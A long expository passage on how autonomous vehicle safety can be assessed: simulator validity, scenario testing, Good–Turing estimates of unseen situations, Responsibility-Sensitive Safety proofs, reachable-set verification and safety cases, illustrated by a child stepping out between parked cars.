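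Next, the tester runs 50,000 simulations and gets a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.0% for the near-miss rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are consistent with a real near-miss rate from about 1.8% to 5%. The extra simulations do not narrow this range unless the tester has other reasons to trust the simulator, such as evidence that it models braking and sensors correctly. Zhao and colleagues call for a Bayesian argument that combines such evidence with the test results, but leave it for future work.

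The check works poorly for crashes, because they are much rarer than near-misses. If the true crash probability is one in a million per scenario, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash. A simulator in which cars never crash would match that result. Zhao and colleagues recognise that an inaccurate simulator may pass the check when the sample is small, and that simulated and real failure rates can be similar even when the failures differ. For example, the simulated car might fail to detect children in low sun, while the real car fails to detect them in rain.

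A test track allows a more direct comparison, because the tester can repeat the same concrete scenarios with the real car. Two transfer rates matter: the share *a* of simulated failures in which the real car also fails, and the share *b* of simulated passes in which it fails. If the scenarios come from the exposure distribution, the real failure probability is

*θ_real = a·θ_sim + b·(1 − θ_sim)*

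Suppose, for illustration, that the simulated car fails in one in a million scenarios and the real car fails in 60% of those. Suppose also that the real car fails in one in a million of the scenarios the simulated car passes. The real car's failure rate is then 1.6 per million, and most of its failures occur in scenarios the simulated car passed.

The tester can measure *a* with a few dozen track runs by repeating scenarios that failed in simulation. Measuring *b* is far harder. If the tester repeats 100 simulated passes on the track and the real car passes them all, *b* could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, which is 30,000 times the simulated failure rate. Track tests can therefore confirm that a simulated failure is real, but they cannot confirm a very low crash rate in this way. They are worst at detecting the more dangerous error, a hazard that the simulator misses. Zhao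 and colleagues note that such a hazard could be catastrophic, whereas developers may be able to tolerate simulated failures that never happen on the road.

The dense reinforcement learning study tested a real car on tracks, so it did not have to simulate the brakes and steering. But the surrounding vehicles were virtual, so the tests cannot show how reliably the car's sensors would detect real ones.

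Regulators have to decide when to accept simulated evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the spring 2026 draft of the guidance for the UN rules covers frameworks for showing that a simulation is credible, meaning accurate enough for the claim it supports. Under a European Commission proposal for that guidance, an assessor may confirm a manufacturer's claims partly through virtual tests, inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Under the proposal, these tests should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. A tool validated only for dry roads would thus be unsuitable for confirming how the car brakes in rain. That limit is sensible, but an assessor still has to know how large the tool's errors are on dry roads.

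### When scenario tests are worth more than miles

Zhao and colleagues argue that current scenario-based testing leaves four questions unanswered: when to stop testing, how much risk remains, whether the tests improve safety more than ordinary driving would, and how simulator errors affect the result. Coverage figures cannot answer the first two because they do not account for exposure.

The accelerated methods do much better on those two questions. A tester can stop when the estimate is precise enough, and the estimate measures the remaining risk. The methods also help developers decide which flaws to fix first, because the weights show which simulated failures would be common in real traffic. But these answers hold only within the traffic model and the simulator. Salako and Muhammad note that such approaches typically need validated models or detailed data.

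The 2025 paper also objects that most statistical studies of scenarios cover particular situations and not the whole ODD. O'Kelly and colleagues, for example, estimate the failure probability *fᵢ* for one kind of highway traffic. An assessor would need a similar estimate for every other kind of situation, and the share *eᵢ* of each. Feng and colleagues cover more of the ODD, with 25 km trips and an urban circuit, but their tests do not include a child between parked cars. The sum also omits any kind of situation nobody has put in the model, which the next section addresses.

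Zhao and colleagues show that whether scenario tests improve safety more than ordinary driving depends on where the flaws are. They assume a single flaw that engineers fix completely once a test reveals it, without introducing another. If the flaw affects a share *θ* of real scenarios, the expected failure probability after *t* random tests is *θ*(1 − *θ*)*ᵗ*. Scenario-based testing spreads the *t* tests evenly over *n* groups. If the flaw lies within one group, and testers draw realistic cases within each group, scenario-based testing is better when that group accounts for less than 1/*n* of real driving, and random testing is better when it accounts for more.

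Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 tests cover driving situations divided into 100 groups, and that a flaw makes the car fail in 1% of the cases in one group. If that group makes up 0.01% of driving, as situations with a hidden child might, random testing has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Scenario-based testing, which runs 100 tests in each group, has a 63% chance. If the group makes up 20% of driving, random testing is almost certain to find the flaw, while scenario-based testing still has a 63% chance. Missing the flaw would also matter far more, because the flaw would cause 2,000 times as many failures.

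Real software has many flaws of both kinds, and the tester does not know in advance where they are, so it is reasonable to split the budget. With 5,000 random tests and 50 tests in each group, the tester would still almost certainly find the common flaw and would have about a 40% chance of finding the rare one. The random tests would also give a direct but imprecise estimate of the failure rate, which the tester could use to check the accelerated estimate.

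## Estimating how much has not been seen

The sum in the previous section, *e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …*, gives the whole risk only if every kind of situation is on the list. Real traffic also contains kinds that nobody has recorded or imagined. Let *U* be the *unseen mass*, the probability that the next situation the car encounters is of a kind not yet observed, and let *f_U* be the probability that the car fails in such an encounter. The probability of failure per encounter is then

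*θ = (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) + U·f_U*

The bracketed term is the known risk, and *U·f_U* is the unseen risk. Suppose 99.99% of encounters are of known kinds, and the car fails in one in 10 million of those but in 1% of the rest. The known risk is then about one failure per 10 million encounters, and the unseen risk is one failure per million encounters. Halving the known risk would lower the total risk by less than 5%.

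Scenario tests, falsification and weighted simulation all use scenarios that somebody has already described, so they measure only the known risk. Even a million perfect simulated runs would not change the unseen risk, *U·f_U*. Road miles do include unseen kinds of situation, so the bound from failure-free driving covers both known and unseen risk, but no developer can drive far enough before release to make that bound tight. In the SOTIF standard's terms, the unseen risk lies in the unknown hazardous area. To estimate it, an assessor needs estimates of both *U* and *f_U*.

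### Counting the kinds seen once

An ordinary driving log contains enough information to estimate *U*. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) traces it to a paper that Good published in 1953. It assumes that encounters are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Take a kind of situation with probability *p*:

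1. The kind is missing from a log of *n* encounters with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it is missing, it adds *p* to the unseen mass. The expected unseen mass is therefore the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all kinds.
2. Now add one more encounter. To appear exactly once in the longer log, the kind must occur at one of *n* + 1 positions and be absent from the other *n*. The probability of that is (*n* + 1)·*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ.
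3. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once. It is *n* + 1 times the expected unseen mass from step 1.

Dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once, *N₁*, by the number of encounters therefore estimates the unseen mass:

*U ≈ N₁ / n*

The result makes intuitive sense because, if an assessor removes one encounter from the log at random, its kind is absent from the rest of the log only if it occurred exactly once. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, derives the same identity and notes that dividing by *n* estimates the unseen mass after *n* − 1 observations, a difference that hardly matters in a long log.

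If a log of a million encounters contains 50 kinds seen exactly once, the unseen mass is about 5 in 100,000. A count of 50 typically varies by about seven in either direction by chance, so the estimate could easily be 15% too high or too low.

A kind that appears once in the log is hardly better understood than one that never appears. By similar reasoning, the probability that the next encounter is of a kind seen once so far is twice the number of kinds seen exactly twice, divided by *n*. With 30 kinds seen twice, this is 6 in 100,000. Including kinds never seen, about 11 of every 100,000 encounters are of a kind the car has met at most once before. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) generalises this idea for machine-learning systems, with an adjustable threshold for how many observations of a kind are enough to rely on.

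### Comparing the estimate with a target

To compare the unseen mass with a target, the assessor has to express both per encounter. If the car has ten encounters per mile, the earlier illustrative limit of one struck pedestrian per million miles becomes one per 10 million encounters. About 500 of those encounters would be of unseen kinds. Even if the known kinds carried no risk, the car would meet the limit only if it hit a pedestrian in at most one in 500 encounters of unseen kinds.

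The indicative EU limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is far stricter. At 25 mph the car has 250 encounters an hour, so the limit allows one death per 2.5 billion encounters. About 125,000 of those encounters are of unseen kinds, and at most one of these 125,000 may be fatal.

### Has every type turned up?

Researchers on automated driving have more often asked whether a list of scenario types is complete. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as the coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers a child must buy to own every player. They add one hypothetical undiscovered type, with a chosen probability of occurring, to the types already found, and simulate how many encounters it takes to see every type with 95% or 99% probability. If the log already contains more encounters than that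 and no new type, they call the list complete down to the chosen probability.

In one worked example, 50,000 highway encounters contain 45 types. Ruling out a missing type with a probability of one in 10,000, at 99% confidence, requires 46,561 encounters, so the list of 45 types passes. For a probability of one in 100,000, it requires 512,982, so the developer has to collect more data.

The 45 known types barely affect these results, and a list of 15 gives almost the same numbers. When the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the others, the test reduces to the failure-free bound, which at 99% confidence is about 4.6 divided by the type's probability. That gives 46,000 encounters in the first case and 460,000 in the second. The simulated figure for the second case therefore looks about 11% too high, though the list would fail either way.

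The confidence level applies to one missing type. If traffic contained 100 types with a probability of one in 10,000 each, a log of 50,000 encounters would miss at least one 49% of the time. The test also sets no limit on the combined frequency of types below the chosen probability, which could be large if there are many.

Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four distributions, including the one with 45 scenario types. The fourth came from real driving data that researchers had sorted by hand into six types, so no seventh could be found. The study therefore demonstrates the calculation but does not show that any real list of types is complete. Hauer and colleagues expect manufacturers to apply the calculation to their own driving records.

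### Completeness and coverage scores

A type can be on the list even though the data contain few of its variations. To measure this, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, describe each recorded activity, such as braking, by a few parameters and estimate their probability distribution. If *f* is the true distribution and *f̂* the estimate, the measure is the expected squared error,

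*E ∫ (f(x) − f̂(x))² dx*

A small error means the data are nearly complete. Nobody knows *f* for real traffic, so the method approximates the error from the data. The paper tests the method on artificial data with a known distribution and on a small set of field data, and reports that it measured completeness correctly in the artificial case.

Squaring makes the measure insensitive to rare events. If the estimate leaves out emergency stops that make up 0.1% of braking and span a similar range of values to ordinary braking, the omission adds only about a millionth as much error as leaving out ordinary braking would. The 2019 paper also leaves missing scenario classes to later work.

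De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose four coverage scores and test them on more than 40,000 km of car and truck journeys, filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. Software extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in. One score measures how many of the possible pairings between these categories and 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", occur in the data. Every pairing occurred at least ten times, so coverage at that threshold was 100%.

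Another score, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, was only about 75%. In the remaining moments, there was no other vehicle nearby or none was doing anything on the list. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise the score to 100%. This would take no new driving. They warn that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would also achieve full coverage while missing important details.

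These scores help find recorded events that nobody has described. For example, they showed that the categories largely ignored vehicles behind the car. But they cannot measure what the recordings lack, so a motorway database with no children in it could still score 100% on all four.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of kinds found so far against the number of encounters. Its slope is the probability that the next encounter adds a new kind. This probability is the unseen mass, so *N₁/n* estimates the slope at the end of the log, even if the assessor doesn't know how many kinds exist.

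*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) tracks how many scenario classes appear over 1,104 hours of simulated driving, divided into 113,767 segments. Under a coarse classification by traffic and environment, all but one of the possible classes had appeared after about 59,000 segments. Under a classification for pedestrian situations, just over 90% of the possible classes appeared. Under the full classification, 3,702 classes never appeared.

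The same drives thus look nearly complete or very incomplete, depending on how finely they are classified. The number 3,702 is not an unseen mass, however, because some of those classes may be extremely rare. Frequencies were uneven in an intermediate classification, where the 15 most common of the 175 observed classes held three-quarters of the segments. A simulator also produces only what its programmers have built into it, so even a flat curve would not establish that no new situations remain on a real street.

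### Many surprises, each of them rare

The usual way to deal with surprises is to drive, find a failure, fix it and drive on. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses two imaginary cars to explain why this may not work. Both meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and both complete a billion test miles. Engineers then fix every surprise they have found. The last row of the table follows from his figures:

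| | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds found in a billion miles | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Almost certainly none left | 1.01 million miles |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |

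In the heavy-tailed case, a thousand successful fixes reduce the car's rate of surprises by 1%. Halving that rate would take about 69 billion test miles.

Both cars meet about 1,000 surprises during the test, so their failure rates look identical, but they differ in how many kinds of surprise they meet only once. For the heavy-tailed car, the Good–Turing estimate is 990 new kinds of surprise per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which matches the rate that remains after the fixes. A developer can therefore check for a heavy tail before spending years on repairs.

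In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing the problems found, and that cars need to detect when they face a surprise. His example also assumes that every fix works. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he doubts this for current systems, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He adds that ordinary things can combine into new situations. For example, a person with a hand on a fixed stop sign may be waiting to cross, but a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is directing traffic.

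The numbers in the table are invented, and in 2018 Koopman himself put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". Counts from fleet logs could help to show whether real surprises follow such a distribution. The argument also concerns how much repairs can achieve, and a car whose surprises were rare enough from the start would not need those repairs. For example, Waymo's low rate of serious-injury crashes already includes any caused by surprises, so surprises of all kinds together posed a low risk of such crashes on its streets, however many kinds exist.

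### What the estimate depends on

The Good–Turing estimate depends heavily on how the assessor sorts encounters into kinds. If all the encounters in a log of a million count as "driving", there is only one kind, seen many times, and the estimate is zero. If the assessor distinguishes them by every detail, no two encounters match, so each kind occurs once and the estimate is 100%.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) study this choice in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They train a neural network to sort the German motorway recordings into catalogues of different sizes, then apply the coupon-collector test to each catalogue. A conference poster by Rossberg (2026) explains that using more categories makes each one more uniform but also rarer, so the developer needs more data to call the catalogue complete. By a standard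 approximation, it takes about 920 encounters to have a 99% chance of seeing all of 100 equally common categories, and about 11,500 for 1,000 categories.

A good classification would keep dividing each kind of scenario until the car was equally likely to fail in every case of the same kind. For the child between parked cars, this might mean separating low sun from high sun, and dark coats from light ones. But nobody knows in advance which details affect a neural network. The motorway study describes each scenario by the positions and speeds of the vehicles, so a new combination of light and clothing would never count as a new kind.

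The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles the log. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Similarly, an estimate based on a log from before electric scooters became common would have been too low for the unseen mass on later streets.

Clustering makes the estimate too low even when the world is stable. If 30 cars in one fleet meet the same flooded underpass during a storm, the log contains that kind of situation 30 times, so it doesn't count towards *N₁*, even though only one independent event occurred. An assessor can reduce this error by counting the storm as a single observation. *Forking* compared a version of the estimate with real text, where words also cluster, and found that it was 86% to 94% of the measured share of new continuations. Driving conditions could cluster much more strongly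 than words do.

Finally, *N₁* counts a sofa on the verge the same as a flood. An assessor can instead add up the severities of the kinds seen once, and the derivation still holds. But suppose one kind occurs once in 10 million encounters and is 10,000 times as harmful as the other unseen kinds. In the million-encounter example, it would account for about 95% of the expected harm from unseen situations, yet 90% of such logs would not contain it. Koopman compares this with studying a million lottery tickets, which will probably not include a grand prize.

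### Handling a situation for the first time

A large unseen mass is not necessarily dangerous, because a good driver can handle a situation without having met it before. Koopman recalls seeing a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it. He felt something was wrong and slowed down, then noticed the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he could not see. If an ADS generalises this way, *f_U* is small, and the unseen risk may be acceptable even with a heavy tail.

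Neural networks generalise to new images, but not reliably. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. A claim that the car generalises therefore needs its own evidence.

The kinds seen exactly once in the driving log stand in for the kinds not yet seen, so dividing the number of failures in those encounters by *n* gives a direct estimate of the unseen risk. Suppose the car handled all 50 such encounters in the illustrative log correctly. By the rule of three, *f_U* could still be as high as 6%, which is 30 times the one in 500 that the pedestrian limit allows. Lowering that 6% to one in 500 takes 1,500 first encounters without a failure. At 5 first encounters per 100,000 encounters and ten encounters per mile, that means driving 3 million miles. The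 failure-free bound requires the same distance for this limit, so waiting for new kinds to appear on the road saves no driving.

A developer can get more evidence by withholding known kinds of situation from training. Engineers remove every example of one kind from the training data, retrain the system and test it on that kind, then repeat this for many others. If the system does almost as well on the withheld kinds as on those it trained on, it probably generalises. Someone other than the developer, who could pick easy kinds, should choose which to withhold, preferably at random from the rarest in the log. The test covers only kinds that somebody has recorded, and unrecorded kinds may be more unusual.

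An independent team can also stage situations that the developer has never seen and measure how often the car recognises that something is unfamiliar and slows down. The team should also count false alarms in ordinary traffic, because otherwise a car that slows for everything would pass. Koopman considers recognition a hard problem because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A car that does recognise one can ask a remote operator for help, but the operator may need tens of seconds to understand the scene, which is far too long if a child steps into the road.

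## Proving safety under stated assumptions

Unlike a driving log, a proof can show how a car will handle a kind of situation that nobody has recorded, as long as the situation satisfies the proof's assumptions. If an engineer proves that a car never runs into a vehicle ahead that brakes at 8 m/s² or less, the result holds whether the driver ahead brakes for a red light, a deer or something nobody has imagined.

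### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposes a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can rule out every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from steering into it, and could avoid such positions only by staying parked. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* a crash. It uses formulas to express the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

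The simplest formula gives the distance a car must keep from the vehicle in front:

*d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f*

- *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles.
- *ρ* is the time the rear car takes to respond.
- *a* is the most it may accelerate during that time.
- *b_r* is the least braking it will then apply.
- *b_f* is the hardest braking it assumes of the front vehicle.

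The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front vehicle's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. In an illustrative case, both vehicles travel at 25 mph. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 0.5-second response time and then brakes at 7 m/s², while the front vehicle brakes at up to 8 m/s². The rear car travels 5.8 m before braking and 10.6 m while braking, and the front vehicle stops in 7.8 m, so the gap must be at least 8.6 m. Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 1.6 m. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules to driving software that runs on remote computers, where such delays matter.

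The proof that a car obeying this rule never hits the vehicle in front works by induction, in which each safe moment leads to another:

1. The car starts from a standstill, and may set off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap is safe, the vehicles cannot touch, because the gap would first have to become unsafe.
3. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car must make the *proper response*. It accelerates by no more than *a* for *ρ* seconds and then brakes at *b_r* or harder. The formula already allows for the worst case, in which the front vehicle brakes at *b_f* until it stops, so the car does not reach it.
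4. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must wait until the gap is safe, so the argument returns to step 2.

An engineer therefore has to analyse only one braking manoeuvre, and the result covers a trip of any length.

Even a short proof can contain a hidden assumption. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study supported by Intel, found that the original formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. If the front vehicle in the example is a truck that can brake at only 4 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 0.8 m, but the car needs 2.25 m. With the smaller gap, the car's calculated stopping point is behind the truck, but the car would hit the truck before reaching that point. Errors like this are a good reason to have software check a proof, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) did for RSS motion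 along a lane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. The car works out a limit for each road user separately and obeys the strictest one. This works because the rules never require the car to speed up for one vehicle while braking for another. They also prove that if every road user followed the rules, nobody would collide.

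Engineers can prove safety this way without verifying the planner, which may contain a neural network. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) builds on an arrangement in which a complex planner drives while the safety condition holds. If the condition fails, a simple controller makes the proper response, and the planner takes over again once the car is comfortably safe. Hasuo explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) that RSS is more about breaking safety down into conditions a computer can check than about how to drive.

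### Checking the present situation while driving

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, calculate how many situations a developer would have to check before release. They count four quantities for each of ten road users, three for each of five lanes, and eight for the car itself. With 20 possible values for each of these 63 quantities, there are about 10⁸² situations, more than the number of atoms in the universe. A falsification search can reach only a tiny fraction of them. On the road, however, the car faces one situation at a time, and its sensors and map supply most of the values. It has to check only the next few seconds of that situation. In every planning cycle, it therefore does the following:

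1. It computes each road user's *reachable set*, which contains every position that person or vehicle could lawfully occupy at each moment.
2. It takes the first part of its planned path and adds a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop or swerving onto the hard shoulder.
3. It checks that the space it could itself occupy, allowing for steering and braking errors, never overlaps with anyone's reachable set.
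4. If the check succeeds, it drives the first part and stores the fallback. If the next cycle produces no safe plan, it carries out the stored fallback, which is safe whatever the others lawfully do.

Reachable sets grow quickly. A vehicle at 10 m/s that can speed up or brake at 8 m/s², but not reverse, will be 6 to 14 m further on after one second and 6 to 66 m further on after three. Long predictions would soon block the whole road, so Pek and colleagues keep the fallback short. Traffic rules shrink the sets further, but deleting only the forbidden areas can leave positions that a vehicle could reach only by first breaking a rule. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) contrasts this deletion with computing all lawful behaviour on a road with a no-passing sign.

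The car also has to finish the calculation in time. Pek has described existing methods as too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff compute a rough, cautious answer first and refine it if time allows.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested the approach on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even when its planner ignored all other traffic. This is good evidence that the check can catch a very bad planner's mistakes, but weaker evidence about the assumptions. According to Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?*, the researchers replayed the recordings to the algorithm, so other road users could not react to the car, and the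 researchers say the method works only if human drivers drive legally. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated a similar check in test drives with a real car. *SanDRA* (2025) applied reachable sets to driving decisions proposed by a language model. Its guarantee also covers only behaviour consistent with the assumed rules.

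### What breaks each assumption

If the proof is valid and the software implements it correctly, the car can cause a crash only when an assumption is false. The rate of such crashes is therefore no higher than the combined rate at which the assumptions fail. An assessor can then ask how often any of a few stated assumptions fails, instead of how many kinds of situation remain unseen. Some of these failures are also easier to count than crashes, because they happen more often and usually hurt nobody. For example, an assessor can use fleet logs to count how often other vehicles brake harder than 8 m/s².

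The first assumption is accurate perception. Engineers can allow for measurement errors of limited size by starting each reachable set from a range of positions and speeds. But no such range covers a child whom the detector has missed entirely, and the error goes undetected unless another sensor detects her. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on independent sensing systems, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving can then support a limit of one death per billion hours. By the rule of three, if each of two systems made no dangerous error in 100,000 hours and their errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. A parked van that hides the child from both systems would break that independence.

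The second assumption is a limit on how sharply other road users accelerate or brake. Koopman and colleagues note that few vehicles can brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that better tyres or brakes can raise the limit, and a vehicle that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it. The car behind can measure how quickly the vehicle ahead slows, but only after it has chosen its following distance. For pedestrians, researchers assume different limits. Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume at most 0.6 m/s² in their evaluation, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use 2 m/s² in an example. Suppose a child is standing in plain view, 1 m from the car's path. She needs 1.8 seconds to reach it under the first limit and 1 second under the second. A car at 17 mph takes 1.6 seconds to stop, so it passes the safety check only under the first limit.

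The third assumption is lawful behaviour, which drivers violate when they run a red light or drive the wrong way. The car can often detect this, and the method of Pek, Koschi and Althoff then drops the assumption for that road user and computes a larger reachable set. By that time, however, there may be no safe manoeuvre left. RSS also requires the car to swerve or brake to avoid someone else's mistake if it can do so without causing another crash. Neither method guarantees more than this because, as *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) points out, both exclude behaviour for which the other party alone would be responsible. A car could therefore satisfy its proof and still crash often in a city of reckless drivers. Responsibility can also be hard to determine, and *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal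 Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can assign blame badly when a vehicle helps someone by departing from the proper response.

The last of the four assumptions is that road friction is known. Koopman and colleagues calculate following distances for two vehicles at 25 m/s (56 mph). A car with good brakes on a good surface needs about 40 m behind a similar vehicle. A car on ice needs 727 m if the vehicle ahead still has excellent grip. Temperature and weather reports give some warning of low friction, and the car can test its brakes from time to time. But the distance it needs depends on the friction under its own tyres along the next stretch of road, which it may be able to measure only when it brakes in an emergency.

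### How fast may the car pass the hidden child?

An automated vehicle can't measure the position or speed of a child hidden behind a parked car, so it has to assume them. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, developed a way to do this for hidden vehicles and demonstrated it in three simulated scenarios. They place an imaginary vehicle at each relevant edge of the automated vehicle's field of view, give it a range of positions, directions and speeds, and compute its reachable set.

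The same idea gives a speed limit for the street with the parked cars. Let *g* be the gap between the parked cars and the path of the moving car, and let *u* be the highest speed assumed for the child. After she comes into view, she needs *g/u* seconds to reach the path. If the car can stop within that time, its front either passes before she arrives or is already stationary, so it cannot run into her, although she may still run into its side. With a reaction time *t* and braking *a*, stopping takes *t + v/a* seconds. The highest safe speed is therefore

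*v = a·(g/u − t)*

With the usual illustrative values of 0.5 seconds and 7 m/s², this gives:

| Assumed top speed of the child | Gap of 1 m | Gap of 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (slow walk) | 8 mph | 23 mph |
| 1.5 m/s (walk) | 3 mph | 13 mph |
| 2 m/s (jog) | Cannot pass | 8 mph |
| 4 m/s (sprint) | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |

Moving a metre away from the parked cars helps more than any plausible improvement in the brakes. The table also shows that with a 1 m gap and a limit of 17 mph, the proof holds only for a child who moves at 0.63 m/s or less, which is slower than a slow walk.

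Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss this case and let the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not jump into the road. The car can then drive at a normal speed, but the proof does not cover a child who runs out. If the car hits her despite braking properly from the moment she appears, it is not responsible under RSS.

### Cautious assumptions and blocked streets

The main objection to stricter assumptions is that they would stop traffic. Koopman and colleagues warn that treating every parked car as if it hid a child about to run out would cause constant gridlock. The same problem arises on open roads if *b_f* is infinite, because the car must then treat every moving vehicle ahead as a stationary wall. The safe gap in the 25 mph example almost doubles, to 16.4 m. Orzechowski and colleagues accept slower driving in the early years so that safety can be proved first.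 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider very defensive driving a failure in itself, because it confuses other drivers and blocks the road.

They reply that regulators should set the parameters. Intel's slides for NIST, the US standards institute, likewise present RSS as an open benchmark that regulators could apply to any manufacturer's technology. Koopman and colleagues propose varying the parameters with the circumstances by dividing the ODD into small regions, each with its own limits on friction, braking and other conditions, and proving safety within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right region. For example, the car might assume that a child is unlikely to appear in the middle of the night, more likely when children are nearby, and very likely when a ball rolls into the street. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between regions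 to future work.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* makes a broader objection: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". The commenter cites toddlers, kangaroos and new kinds of personal transport, whose movements nobody can predict reliably. This is a sound argument against an unconditional guarantee. But a conditional proof needs only an assumed limit on how fast a kangaroo can move, not a prediction of what it will do. The assumption can still be false. If a car applies a pedestrian's maximum speed to someone on an electric scooter, it may not detect the error until the scooter moves.

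Choosing the parameters openly is better than leaving them inside a company's planner, because parents, drivers and regulators can argue about a published number. But a published number can still be wrong. If a regulator assumes that a hidden child moves at no more than 1 m/s, and recordings show that half the children who emerge between parked cars move faster, the proof does not cover that half. An assessor then has to use traffic data and tests to estimate how often the car would hit those children.

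## Deciding on release and watching the fleet

A proof covers some of the ways a child might step out, staged tests cover others, and driving logs help estimate how often the car will meet something new. Whoever decides on release has to judge what the combined evidence establishes. Developers usually set out the reasoning in a safety case, then have to keep checking it against what the fleet does in service. Waymo has twice deployed a fix and then had more incidents of the same kind.

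### From evidence to a claim

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for Britain's defence science laboratory. The templates cover autonomous systems with machine-learned parts. A *claim* is a statement that the system has some property, *evidence* consists of facts, and an *argument* is the reasoning that connects the facts to the claim. Evidence can't directly support a claim as vague as "the system is adequately safe", so the safety case's author breaks it into sub-claims until evidence can confirm or refute each one. A claim asserted without support is an assumption.

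The safety case for a driverless taxi might be that the car rarely causes harm in known kinds of situation, copes well enough with unfamiliar ones and stops safely at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), and that the developer will notice and correct mistakes. Weighted simulations support the claim about known situations, and counts of the kinds of situation seen only once support the claim about unfamiliar ones.

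Further down, one branch might contain the claim that, in a school zone, the car does not hit a child who appears at least 10 m ahead from between stationary vehicles. The 10 m figure is illustrative.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives at no more than 17 mph beside stationary vehicles | Logs of 50,000 passes | The logs contain parked cars but no queues of waiting traffic |
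| It starts to brake within 0.5 seconds of the child coming into view | 3,000 staged encounters without a late response | Testers staged none of them in low sun |
| It brakes at 7 m/s² or more | Track tests on dry asphalt | The ODD includes wet asphalt, where the car manages only 4 m/s² |

The stopping-distance formula supplies the argument, because a car that satisfies all three sub-claims stops 2 m short of the child.

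Bloomfield and colleagues call such doubts *defeaters*. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. The wet road is one, because at 4 m/s² the car needs 11 m to stop and hits the child. The developer has to change the car, for example by lowering its limit to 16 mph in the wet. An *undercutting* defeater, such as the missing tests in low sun, weakens the support for a claim that may still be true, so the developer may only need more evidence. The tests also lack queues of cars, and a real collision has involved one. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings on the Santa Monica collision, in which the child got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed in front of it.

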